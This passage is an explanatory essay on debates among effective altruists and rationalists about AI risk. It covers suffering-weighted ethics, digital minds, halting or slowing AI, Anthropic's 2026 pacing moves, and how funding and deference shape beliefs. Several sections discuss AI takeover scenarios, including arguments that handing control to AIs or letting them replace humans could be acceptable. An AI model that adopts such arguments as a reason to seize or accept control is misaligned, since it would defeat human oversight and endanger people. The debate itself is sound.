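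The case for preventing extinction depends on the weight given to suffering. Suppose, using invented numbers, that if humanity survives, there is a 90% chance of a future worth +100 and a 10% chance of one worth −100. Survival is then worth +80 on average. If suffering counts 20 times as much as happiness, the bad future is worth −2,000 and survival is worth −110 on average. Someone with these values would have little reason to fund efforts to prevent extinction, but a strong reason to make the bad future less likely.

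Suffering-focused writers can also rank alignment failures differently. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips might have little reason to create minds that suffer. Tomasik has argued that an AI with almost human values could be more dangerous in this respect, because it would care about minds but might get something terribly wrong. Other people find imperfect alignment reassuring because the AI would still care about minds.

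Few people accept all of this. If suffering has enough weight, an empty universe is better than one with trillions of happy people and a few in agony, which many people find absurd. Predicting which actions prevent suffering in the far future is also at least as hard as predicting which ones improve *F*. Tomasik has long urged people who share his values to cooperate with those who don't, and they have plenty to cooperate on. In the example, someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally would also want to reduce the chance of the bad future.

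### Digital minds and AI successors

Most of the happiness or suffering at stake might be that of digital beings rather than humans. MacAskill expects digital beings to eventually outnumber wild animals by more than a billion to one even within our solar system, partly because the sun gives off two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. Nobody knows whether digital beings can have good or bad lives, but with numbers this large, the answer may matter more than anything else in deciding which dangers should come first.

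MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two opposite mistakes. If people own digital beings as they own software today, those beings might suffer, or have much worse lives than they could have had. But if digital beings get full voting rights, they could soon outvote humans on everything. A million digital beings, doubling in number every year, would outnumber today's humans within 14 years. People who think human values have special importance would regard that as losing almost everything, while others would see a successful democracy with many new citizens.

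The same question affects how bad an AI takeover would be. In a passage quoted in *We owe the future, but why?*, MacAskill contrasts a takeover with extinction from a pandemic. After a pandemic, civilisation would end if no other species rebuilt it, but AIs that took over might continue it for billions of years, and he calls it an open question how good that would be. His model in *Better Futures* gives a takeover by valueless AI a score of zero, so someone who thinks the AIs might have rich and happy lives should give a takeover a higher score. One effective altruist has argued that utilitarians therefore can't justify delaying AI by the risk of extinction alone, and need a further reason, such as that the AIs would suffer or wouldn't be conscious in a way that matters.

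The philosopher Peter Singer faced a version of this choice when the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about aliens who might do away with humanity and be happier here than we are. Cowen said he didn't know any utilitarians who would sign up to fight on the aliens' side. "Okay, you've just met one," Singer replied. In the discussion of MacAskill's post, one commenter found Singer's answer chilling, while another thought that people worry about digital beings outnumbering us because they wrongly give humans a special status.

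Someone can welcome posthuman successors and still reject replacement by AI. Torres (2026), a hostile critic, objects in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* to using "successionism" only for the belief that AIs are our rightful heirs. Torres says many people in Silicon Valley reject that belief but want aligned superintelligence to help them merge with machines or upload their minds, which could also end our biological species. Whether this counts as extinction depends on whether an uploaded person is still one of us.

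Others have lowered their hopes. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He would have preferred another outcome, but thought this one much better than everyone dying. Teslo, who had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks, found that many people there regard it as one of the better possibilities.

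### Hendrycks's charge against utilitarians

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, thinks such views are themselves a danger. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he argues that many influential people at AI companies lean towards total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the total wellbeing of all sentient beings. On this view, we should give AIs nearly everything if they could turn electricity into happiness far more efficiently than humans can.

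Hendrycks cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that calls such AIs "super-beneficiaries" and considers a compromise in which they get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. The universe is so large that this share might still make humans very rich, and a utilitarian would give up almost nothing. Hendrycks replies that nobody will be able to control the outcome so precisely. If the public voted to keep humans in charge of everything, utilitarians might think this sacrificed too much future happiness and release AIs capable of taking control, even at some risk of human extinction.

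He concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction. Much of his evidence for utilitarian influence is about who has worked with, lived with or married whom, which doesn't show what any of them would do. He also cites one person's estimate, from the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because they think AI will be morally superior.

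More direct evidence comes from Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog and has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they are more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly. The gamble in *No Easy Eutopia* also fits Hendrycks's charge better than evidence from anyone's marriage does. An alignment researcher who read MacAskill's summary concluded that it could be worth substantially raising the risk of extinction if this raised the chance of a much better future by more.

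Effective altruists had several answers to Hendrycks. One was that even someone who wants a universe of happy AIs has to solve alignment first, because a misaligned superintelligence would pursue some arbitrary goal instead of anybody's wellbeing. Utilitarians can also favour human control because they doubt that AIs can be happy, or fear that AIs will be miserable. Another objection was that Hendrycks treats an unwelcome conclusion as proof that impartiality is wrong, though slave owners would also have disliked what impartiality implied.

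Hendrycks prefers Eigenism, the theory that people should care more about those they are more closely connected to. A critic said the paper on Eigenism gives a family dog about three-quarters as much weight as all strangers from other cultures combined, which also conflicts with common sense.

These replies give a utilitarian good reasons not to rush, but they don't fully answer Hendrycks's example, in which people believe they have solved alignment and must choose between human control and a much happier universe. MacAskill answers it better by saying that his essays don't require anyone to maximise good outcomes by any means, and that special obligations to people alive today generally favour survival. A utilitarian in the discussion of his post added that they would need to be very confident of the benefits before supporting anything that looked like an atrocity, and that such confidence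 is almost impossible to get in practice.

How reassuring this is depends on whether people would keep to it once they controlled a superintelligence. Hendrycks wants the government to block utilitarian influence inside AI companies once AI can do more of the research. That would require officials to judge people's moral philosophy, and it wouldn't stop a plotter with different beliefs. Preventing any small group from giving AI secret loyalties or keeping the most powerful systems to itself would guard against plotters whatever their beliefs.

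## Whether to halt AI, slow it or work inside the companies

People who fear AI takeover more than any other danger still disagree about how to prevent it. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the race to superintelligence. Some people want to slow it down instead, while others take jobs at AI companies and try to make them safer. How drastic a plan they favor depends more on how much of the danger they think smaller measures can remove than on their p(doom)s.

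Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten measures, such as better tests and stronger security, would each remove a tenth of the remaining risk. Together they would cut a 20% risk to about 7% and a 95% risk to about 33%, so someone who believes the higher figure has even more reason to want them. But if each measure removed only a thousandth of the remaining risk, all ten would reduce the pessimist's 95% to about 94%. If a worldwide halt would remove four-fifths of the danger, a campaign that made a halt just two percentage points more likely would cut the pessimist's risk by about 1.5 points, more than all ten measures combined.

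MIRI's staff are campaigning for a halt because they think smaller measures barely help. MacAskill says he doesn't know anyone who puts the chance of ruin at 10% and thinks only a halt would lower it, though someone could hold both views. This makes sense, because people who expect ordinary safety work to fail usually expect ruin too.

### The halt MIRI wants

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international authority to monitor every cluster of more than eight of 2024's best AI chips. According to a book review in *Transformer*, a publication about AI, they would also make it illegal to publish research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques, and would have countries enforce these rules by treaty, backed by the threat of bombing data centres. The ban on research supports the limit on chips because, if algorithms kept improving, a cluster small enough to escape monitoring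 might eventually be able to train a dangerous system.

The treaty would have no end date. But Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help. Rob Bensinger of MIRI says that self-driving cars and narrow AI for medical research are a separate matter.

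Transformer's reviewer found these demands understandable given Yudkowsky and Soares's belief that superintelligence may arrive without warning, which means the next training run could be the fatal one. But the reviewer complained that Yudkowsky and Soares hardly explain why governments should choose these particular measures, or why other proposals would fall short. Collier thinks this omission matters because slightly different accounts of how AI takes over lead to substantially different policies.

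Another dispute is whether a ban could work. Bensinger says governments are quick to ban things and have often coordinated to ban things far less dangerous than superintelligence. Scott Alexander, who supports campaigning for a pause in principle, replied that he doesn't think anyone has ever banned something as valuable and as far along as AI well enough for the ban to serve as a model. Both points seem right. Earlier bans show that countries can agree to give up a technology, but they don't show that countries can agree to give up one that already earns its makers tens of billions of dollars a year.

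### The argument between Bensinger and MacAskill

In a short Twitter review of the book, MacAskill called the risk of misaligned takeover "enormously important" but dismissed the halt in a single sentence. He thought a halt was extremely unlikely and that pushing for one would distract people from concrete technical and governance work. He also thought it could do harm if governments handled it badly, because stopping the leading companies would let others catch up.

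Bensinger replied that he understood MacAskill to be saying that companies would solve alignment with help from AI and that governments had no need to monitor chips. In his view, MacAskill was "more or less calling on governments to sit back and let it happen". Bensinger listed several things that would have to be true for this to end well, including that progress stays gradual and that even the least careful companies behave responsibly. He doubted that anyone could be more than 90% confident in all of them together, which would leave at least a 10% chance of ruin. He wrote that you would stop your family from boarding a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing, and that if it were the only plane out of a war zone, you would at least be loud about how bad the situation was.

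He also objected to MacAskill's reasons for rejecting the halt. He argued that calling a policy unlikely can be self-fulfilling, because it discourages people from arguing for it. In his view, anyone who thinks governments should step in under certain conditions can say so publicly and let others judge whether those conditions hold.

MacAskill answered that Bensinger had misunderstood him. He thought the chance of AI takeover was high but not extremely high, and gave 1–40% as an example range. His own estimate is at the low end. For a risk of that size he recommended an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, meaning many technical and political measures that each help a bit. Many would be easy, and some would slow down an intelligence explosion. He favoured monitoring chips, and thought the option of slowing AI down in future would be extremely valuable. He conceded that he had worded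 his sentence about the halt poorly, and that readers who didn't know his other work could have missed how alarmed he was.

MacAskill still worried that the book's message might lead people to neglect easier measures, accept a dangerous centralisation of AI, or give up because they decided a decades-long ban would never happen. He had recently tried to persuade someone who was rich enough to double philanthropic spending on AI safety. He failed because this person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI, which they considered stupid. MacAskill guessed that an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* was largely to blame.

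Bensinger thought MacAskill had also misread MIRI, by criticising the book as if it depended on a sudden jump in AI ability. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, told Bensinger he was putting far too much weight on one paragraph and reading it too literally. But Habryka also thought MacAskill had misdescribed the policies the book proposes and been much too dismissive of them.

Buck Shlegeris is less optimistic than MacAskill but agreed with much of his review. Bensinger's reply surprised him so much that he privately asked Bensinger how he had interpreted "enormously important". Bensinger said it had seemed like something a person might say about a 1 in 10,000 risk. He later wondered whether it was an Oxford philosopher's way of saying that we are playing Russian roulette with the world.

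Shlegeris thought that people at MIRI often hear "this will probably be fine because of Y" as "my plan Y guarantees that this will be fine", even though Y is often just something the speaker believes about the world. Bensinger did this when he took MacAskill's expectation of gradual progress as a proposal to build superintelligence as fast as possible. Shlegeris also defended MacAskill's choice of which claim to criticise. Yudkowsky and Soares could have argued only that the risk is unacceptably high, which would be enough to justify most of their policies, but they chose to emphasise a much stronger claim, so reviewers could reasonably respond to that.

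By the end, Bensinger thought that he and MacAskill might agree on most of what mattered. If MacAskill accepted that a slowdown or halt would be good in principle, that the companies were behaving irresponsibly and that governments should monitor computing power, that agreement was "overwhelmingly more important" to MIRI than whether the risk was 20–50% or higher. But Bensinger wished MacAskill had told his Twitter readers about these points of agreement.

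They agreed less than this suggests. MacAskill wanted the option to slow down later, but at the time he leaned towards faster progress, partly because he thought society would then recognise the danger sooner. Another commenter asked how a collection of small measures could add up to decades of delay or to a safe AGI, and why one of those measures couldn't be to propose a plan that would actually work. An approach that includes everything should include a campaign for a halt. The best reason to leave it out is that it might make the other measures harder. MacAskill's story about the donor is some evidence of that, though it is only one conversation. He said he was fairly agnostic about whether the book did more good than harm.

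### The 2023 debate about a pause

People were already arguing about whether to slow down immediately or later when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023. In it, the institute called on AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky didn't sign, because he thought six months was far too little. In his *Time* article, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

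That September, effective altruists held their own debate about pausing AI. Nora Belrose argued that a pause would backfire by slowing down alignment researchers, who learn most from working with the best models. Chips and algorithms would keep improving in the meantime, so AI might advance in a sudden jump once the pause ended.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, now wants to slow AI down but still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says the extra time would have been hard to use because the models of that period couldn't act as coherent agents or do much deceiving. Studying alignment with them, he argues, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn so much from current models that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

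This is a reasonable point about research, but governments could also have used the time. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI. They wrote that the world still lacked the technical means and the institutions to do this. Governments could have started building both in 2023 without waiting for better models, and the three years would have helped. But the lack of these means and institutions is also a reason to doubt that a voluntary six-month pause would have held in 2023.

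### What delay costs people alive now

Disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people every day, and an aligned superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths. Bostrom therefore argues in one paper that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. His earlier *Astronomical Waste* favoured long delays, but this paper leans against them because it considers only people who already exist.

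In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence arrives safely, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, building it now is better than never building it when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%, so Soares's estimate of at least 95% could be just below that limit. If superintelligence raised the average from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%.

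Few people face a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, and MIRI doesn't want to wait forever. Bostrom's next model calculates how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk over time. When the initial risk is low, launching immediately is usually best. When it is higher, the best delay is typically a few years, and longer if people care less about the distant parts of their own lives. Waiting is most useful when safety research makes slow but real progress. If it makes almost none and the risk is extremely high, the best choice in the model is never to launch. Someone who accepted Bostrom's values and MIRI's view of alignment could therefore support a very long halt.

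About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, then by a rough calculation, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses only if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is 20% and that a year of research would remove a tenth of it should wait, because the risk would fall by two points. If they thought the risk was 2%, the same research would reduce it by only 0.2 points, and they should not wait.

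In many cases, Bostrom prefers to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

In the discussion of the paper, readers objected that people also care about what happens after they die. Bostrom replied that he wasn't claiming his chosen perspective was correct, or that he would endorse it overall. When a critic said society shouldn't base its decisions on that perspective, he answered that governments usually count even fewer people, since they care relatively little about foreigners. That is true, but it doesn't make the narrower view right. Even modest concern for future generations would justify waiting longer. The paper is most useful as a reply to anyone who thinks delay does no harm.

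### The case for and against joining a company

Amodei justifies building AI himself by arguing that other people will build it anyway and that how they do it matters enormously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "race to the top" in which a careful company shows that good practices are possible and its rivals copy them. When new recruits say that a safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

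Roger Dearnaley, a LessWrong commenter, put numbers on the argument under StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Suppose a fast race has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic wins and only a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then be a bad bet. But this assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't change the race. If its presence makes everyone hurry and lowers all the odds by 25 points, a slower race without Anthropic would have an 85% chance of going well when someone else wins, which is better than the 80% chance when Anthropic wins the fast race.

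Alexander thinks the world would be worse off if safety-minded people had stayed away. In an argument with Bensinger, he imagined a race between OpenAI, Meta and xAI with almost no serious alignment research. The world might have gained a couple of years, but he thinks they would have been useless, because public concern grows as AI gets more powerful and so would have come later too. Calling those years useless seems too strong, since researchers could have used them for alignment work that doesn't depend on public concern.

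Bensinger thinks effective altruists did great harm by supplying early money and talent to two of the leading AI companies. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3 before he founded Anthropic. But MIRI has a similar history. Transformer's *Book Review* recounts that Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to their first major backer. OpenAI's Sam Altman has credited Yudkowsky with doing more than anyone else to accelerate AGI.

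Bensinger also accuses Amodei and people around Open Philanthropy of a double standard. He says they assume, until somebody proves otherwise, that alignment will work out and that governments can't coordinate. In other kinds of engineering, the builder has to show that the thing is safe. Shlegeris thought the accusation was somewhat fair for Anthropic but not for the researchers who had worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy. He said those researchers had worried about misaligned superintelligence for years and rated the danger higher than Amodei did.

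This difference may explain much of Anthropic's strategy. Amodei has said there is a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", but Shlegeris believes he puts the chance of catastrophic misalignment below 5%. If Shlegeris is right, most of the risk Amodei sees comes from something other than misaligned AI, such as misuse by criminals or authoritarian governments. Someone with those fears has much more reason to want a careful company in the lead than someone who thinks no company can control a superintelligence.

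In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic's actual strategy is to race to the most capable AI it can control, then use its lead over its rivals to do alignment research before going further. This resembles Bostrom's advice to hurry and then pause. CA23 grants that the plan is one of very few complete ones, that Anthropic's models behave better than OpenAI's, and that commercial success brings political influence. The main practical objection is that Anthropic may have a lead of less than a month, which would leave little time to solve alignment.

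Nate Soares doesn't claim to know whether joining the race is wrong. But in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), posted under his LessWrong username, he says people who build superintelligence because they can't stop others from doing so have an even greater duty to do everything they can to change that situation. He thinks Anthropic's leaders have failed in this duty. Soares says that when a television interviewer asked Amodei in September whether he believed AI could kill everyone, Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was not all that high.

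### Anthropic in 2026

For several years Anthropic had a policy of pausing if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, and that critics raised the decision again before the company went public in November. A defender can argue that a company that stops alone gives up its influence while its rivals carry on. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the commitments, and a promise to pause is only useful if the company keeps it when pausing is expensive.

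After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic made temporary changes to its pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step, but the whole industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify. In September, Amodei proposed a similar plan that would begin with independent evaluators inside each company and end with an agreement between countries.

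This did not satisfy the people who signed *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale. They accused the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors while quietly weakening its promises, and concluded that it is "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety led the effort. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. Soares and Max Tegmark signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting AI to advance faster. The signers evidently agree that Anthropic doesn't deserve its reputation, but they can't all want it to do the same thing instead.

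Some critics go further and call the companies' warnings a marketing trick. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answered this in October by pointing out that the leaders who warn about AI were giving the same warnings before they had companies to promote. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half of whom gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. This is good evidence that the leaders are sincere, but it doesn't refute the charge that they are reckless, which is more serious if they believe their own warnings.

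On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers someone would have to steal to copy it. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to alignment and related work. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days.

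In the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout takeoff, the model estimate is that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

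Gould and Bostock (2026) got similar results in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by just 37 days, because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their work doesn't independently confirm the earlier result. But both results are far below the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September.

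The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when you need to stop the car. After seeing the 14-day wait, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 instead of 50. A commenter on LessWrong asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and planned to use its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another thought that an employee would expose any deception because Amodei had announced the delay so publicly.

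Dearnaley defended the announcement as a set of sacrifices, not just a delay. He has a point, because the estimate of two to three days measures only how much later dangerous AI arrives. It leaves out whatever 100 more people might achieve on alignment and the benefit of making the model harder to steal. But Anthropic could have moved those people without delaying anything, so only part of the benefit comes from the delay itself.

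Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in October that Anthropic sometimes makes substantial sacrifices to do the right thing and is sometimes deeply disappointing (Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). He thinks Amodei has to believe that careful work and moderate caution can make AI safe, because nothing else would justify the race to the top. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he considers the "top" that Anthropic is racing toward woefully inadequate for superintelligence, and points out that a company in second place can still set a good example.

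Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland and his colleagues think that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, they would want the United States to resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race, while also trying to slow China.

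## How selection, deference and money shape what people believe

Critics often attribute the fear of AI in these movements to who joined, whom members trust and who pays them, rather than to arguments about AI itself. All three explanations have some truth, though similar pressures also act on people who aren't worried.

### Who joins and which arguments survive

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who puts the chance of doom at about 10%, thinks people go wrong when they treat catastrophe as nearly certain. One of his main reasons is that a small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no comparable community has put similar effort into finding arguments that it isn't.

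Members of his forecasting group, Samotsvety, compared this to the defence of Christianity. Far more people defend Christianity full-time than attack it full-time, so the defenders can answer nearly every objection a casual sceptic raises, whether or not Christianity is true. Somebody who hears the case for AI risk and thinks it's nonsense will usually go and do something else. Their reasons might be weak if you asked for them straight away, but much better after several years of work. Chomanski and Prunkl (2025) noticed a similar gap in philosophy, where scepticism about existential risk from AI has received only limited attention despite extensive media coverage.

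Suppose 1,000 people read the arguments that superintelligence is dangerous, and 100 find them convincing. Half of those 100 go to work on AI safety, as do 9 of the other 900. In a survey of the field, 50 of its 59 members, or 85%, would say they were convinced, even though the arguments persuaded only 10% of readers. Critics of the 2026 Summit survey made a related complaint about its sample.

Selection can also make concern about AI look smaller than it is. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. If they no longer answer surveys of effective altruists, those surveys will understate how much of the movement's talent has moved into AI safety.

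Some people may also want the danger to be real. *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk* is a first-person account by someone with a background in mathematics and computer science, whose skills already brought wealth, fun and respect. The only thing missing was cosmic significance, which work on existential risk offered.

Sempere noticed that people often become more worried after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, and he suspects social pressure. He had taken part in a rationality camp for young people, and he thinks that taking people out of their normal lives for long periods makes them more open to strange ideas, right or wrong. (An instructor told him that the camp had been trying to fix this since 2019.)

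A far more pessimistic commenter replied that the wider world puts stronger pressure on people in the opposite direction, toward dismissing the risk, because machines overthrowing humanity sounds like science fiction. This commenter had needed time, concrete scenarios and people to talk to before they could weigh the arguments properly. Moving to a place where others take the subject seriously might therefore remove a bias instead of adding one.

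The commenter also thought that people had put plenty of effort into arguing against the risk, though much of it was shallow, good enough to win a casual argument. The commenter argued that the imbalance should matter less after so many years, because the thousandth argument for a view is much less likely to change someone's mind than the tenth, and anyone can read and judge the existing ones.

That last point works better for the worried side than for the sceptics. If most sceptics discuss the question only casually, their side may have developed few of its possible arguments. The closest thing to a test was the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate, in which the sceptics stayed sceptical but found no rebuttal that persuaded their opponents. This is some evidence that there is no easy refutation, but they studied the question for only two months, and someone who spent a career on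 it might find one.

### Shared beliefs that look like independent agreement

Nobody can check every argument about AI, so it often makes sense to adopt the opinion of someone who has studied the subject. This becomes a problem when others count the borrowed opinion as an independent one.

Suppose you start out 50% confident that an argument is sound, and three people each have a 70% chance of judging it correctly. If all three study it separately and call it sound, you should be about 93% confident. If two of them just copied the first, you should be only 70% confident, although an outsider would see three people endorsing the argument in both cases.

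In a personal comment on Sempere's essay, a member of 80,000 Hours' staff described finding the arguments of people with high estimates fairly persuasive and arriving at a middling-to-high probability, then marking it down to near 5% because of worries like Sempere's. The staff member called this deferring "at a discount" and pointed out that if listeners halve every estimate they hear, someone who believes 30% has a reason to say 60%. Another commenter agreed that the incentive could exist but hadn't seen anyone act on it.

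The same commenter asked why so many people settle on 5%. The relevant factors are uncertain by many orders of magnitude, so 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million should be about as easy to defend as 1 in 20, yet hardly anyone gives such figures. The commenter suspected that 5% is just what people say when they can't rule something out. If so, the agreement on 5% is better evidence of how people round than of how risky AI is.

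Deference can also affect which arguments people feel free to use. Sempere thought his friends expected him to accept as settled Soares's case that Carlsmith's six-step method is biased. He wanted to give some weight to both Soares's case and Carlsmith's structure. The pessimistic commenter liked Soares's arguments but agreed it would be wrong to say they had "debunked" the idea that doom requires many steps.

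The best-known academic study of these habits is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues. It examines web forums, career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and argues that several overlapping communities have merged into one that sustains itself by recruiting people and producing knowledge at the same time. A student might find the subject on a forum, get career advice from people who read the same forum, and then enter a contest whose judges know the same arguments. This account of how a shared outlook spreads is plausible, but it doesn't show how many people would have reached the same view alone. A community that had found a real danger would probably recruit and publish in much the same way.

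Some of the people involved try to discourage deference. One careers adviser at 80,000 Hours tries to explain the reasons for each claim, say how confident they are in it, and get people to think about the decision themselves or discuss it with others. The adviser rejected the idea that the job involves charismatic persuasion.

The estimates show that deference has limits. Attendees of the 2026 Summit disagreed widely about the risk, which would be very odd if they had all copied the same few people. They may still have borrowed the assumptions behind their estimates, such as that AGI is coming soon and will matter more than almost anything else. In the 2023 debate, too, each group thought it would learn most from whether people it already trusted changed their minds.

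### What Open Philanthropy pays for

A funder can affect what a field believes without persuading anybody, because its grants determine who can afford to keep working in it. Open Philanthropy mostly recommends grants for other donors to make. Its largest partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

In late 2024, a member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team tried to correct what people in both movements were saying about its grants. The staff member said most guesses about why it had refused someone were wrong. Like most funders, it turns down the vast majority of the opportunities it sees. Often it thinks the work is good but better suited to another donor, or less important than other things that quarter.

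Most of its AI money had gone to training people and to basic research, because it was very unsure how large the risk was and what would reduce it. Its own AI teams spent almost no time advocating particular policies. It had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about something fundamental, including some who doubted that AI poses any catastrophic risk. It also advised more than 20 other donors, and over the previous year had helped move tens of millions of dollars from them to groups working on catastrophic risks.

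A critic in the discussion thought this overstated the other donors' importance. The critic estimated that Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, roughly 95% of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced. The critic concluded that a project Good Ventures disliked would usually go unfunded, however good Open Philanthropy's staff thought it was. The staff member said the 95% figure was wrong, particularly for AI policy, and the critic offered to bet on it.

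Good Ventures did exclude certain kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, saying it wasn't the right funder for them. The staff member replied that other donors had millions of dollars available for this work but that good projects were scarce. The critic thought good people existed but that Open Philanthropy didn't know them, partly because of its earlier choices.

Rationalists most resent the exclusion of their own groups from funding. Good Ventures barred Open Philanthropy from recommending grants to organisations that build the rationalist community, even for their other projects. This made Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, ineligible for these grants. According to one account, Moskovitz didn't believe in the work and felt that funding it hurt his reputation.

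Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, said he spent about 40% of a year and a half trying to reform effective altruism and then gave up. He now thinks most of what effective altruists do about alignment is harmful. Relations became bad enough that, by his account, he took actions, within reasonable bounds, to get the effective altruist community to shut down or disappear, including advocating for people to be fired and urging others to reconsider their ties to it. MIRI did get money from Open Philanthropy, and its complaint, as in Bensinger's charge of a double standard, is more about judgement than money.

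None of this suggests that Open Philanthropy pays people to give a particular p(doom). It published reviews of Carlsmith's report by people who disagreed enormously and paid for the 2023 debate with the sceptics. Its money probably affects which projects exist more than it affects people's estimates. The critic suspected that its staff might misjudge projects that Good Ventures had strong opinions about, because they had to stay on good terms with their main donor. A grant programme also can't do much about selection, because people who conclude that AI is safe are unlikely to apply for grants to work on AI safety.

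### Speaking softly in public

Some rationalists also complain that effective altruists understate the danger in public to protect their influence. Habryka thinks effective altruist leaders are mostly interested in short-term power and in protecting themselves. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin makes the narrower charge that Anthropic tells effective altruists and rationalists what they want to hear but doesn't honestly tell governments how bad the situation is. He thinks dozens of the people making Anthropic's models more capable would refuse to do the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

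Some public statements fit the complaint. On the day of the flotation, So8res (Nate Soares) wrote that Amodei had told a television interviewer that Jacob Coxon hadn't been mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon, the researcher whose resignation set off September's panic, contradicted this almost immediately.

But the Open Philanthropy staff member criticised the leading AI companies bluntly in the same post, writing that they were creating enormous risks to humanity, that their precautions were inadequate, and that people should celebrate whistleblowers. The staff member also wrote that Open Philanthropy's grantees criticised the companies too rarely. A mild tone can also mislead people when nobody is hiding anything, as MacAskill's did in his argument with Bensinger.

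Buck Shlegeris has defended moderates more generally. He argues that people who want companies to adopt modest precautions have to persuade staff who know the subject well and will notice mistakes, whereas someone campaigning among the general public can make more mistakes without being caught. This is a fair point about technical details, but it is less convincing about the size of the risk, because a moderate who needs the companies' cooperation has an obvious reason not to dwell on it.

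### Anthropic's money

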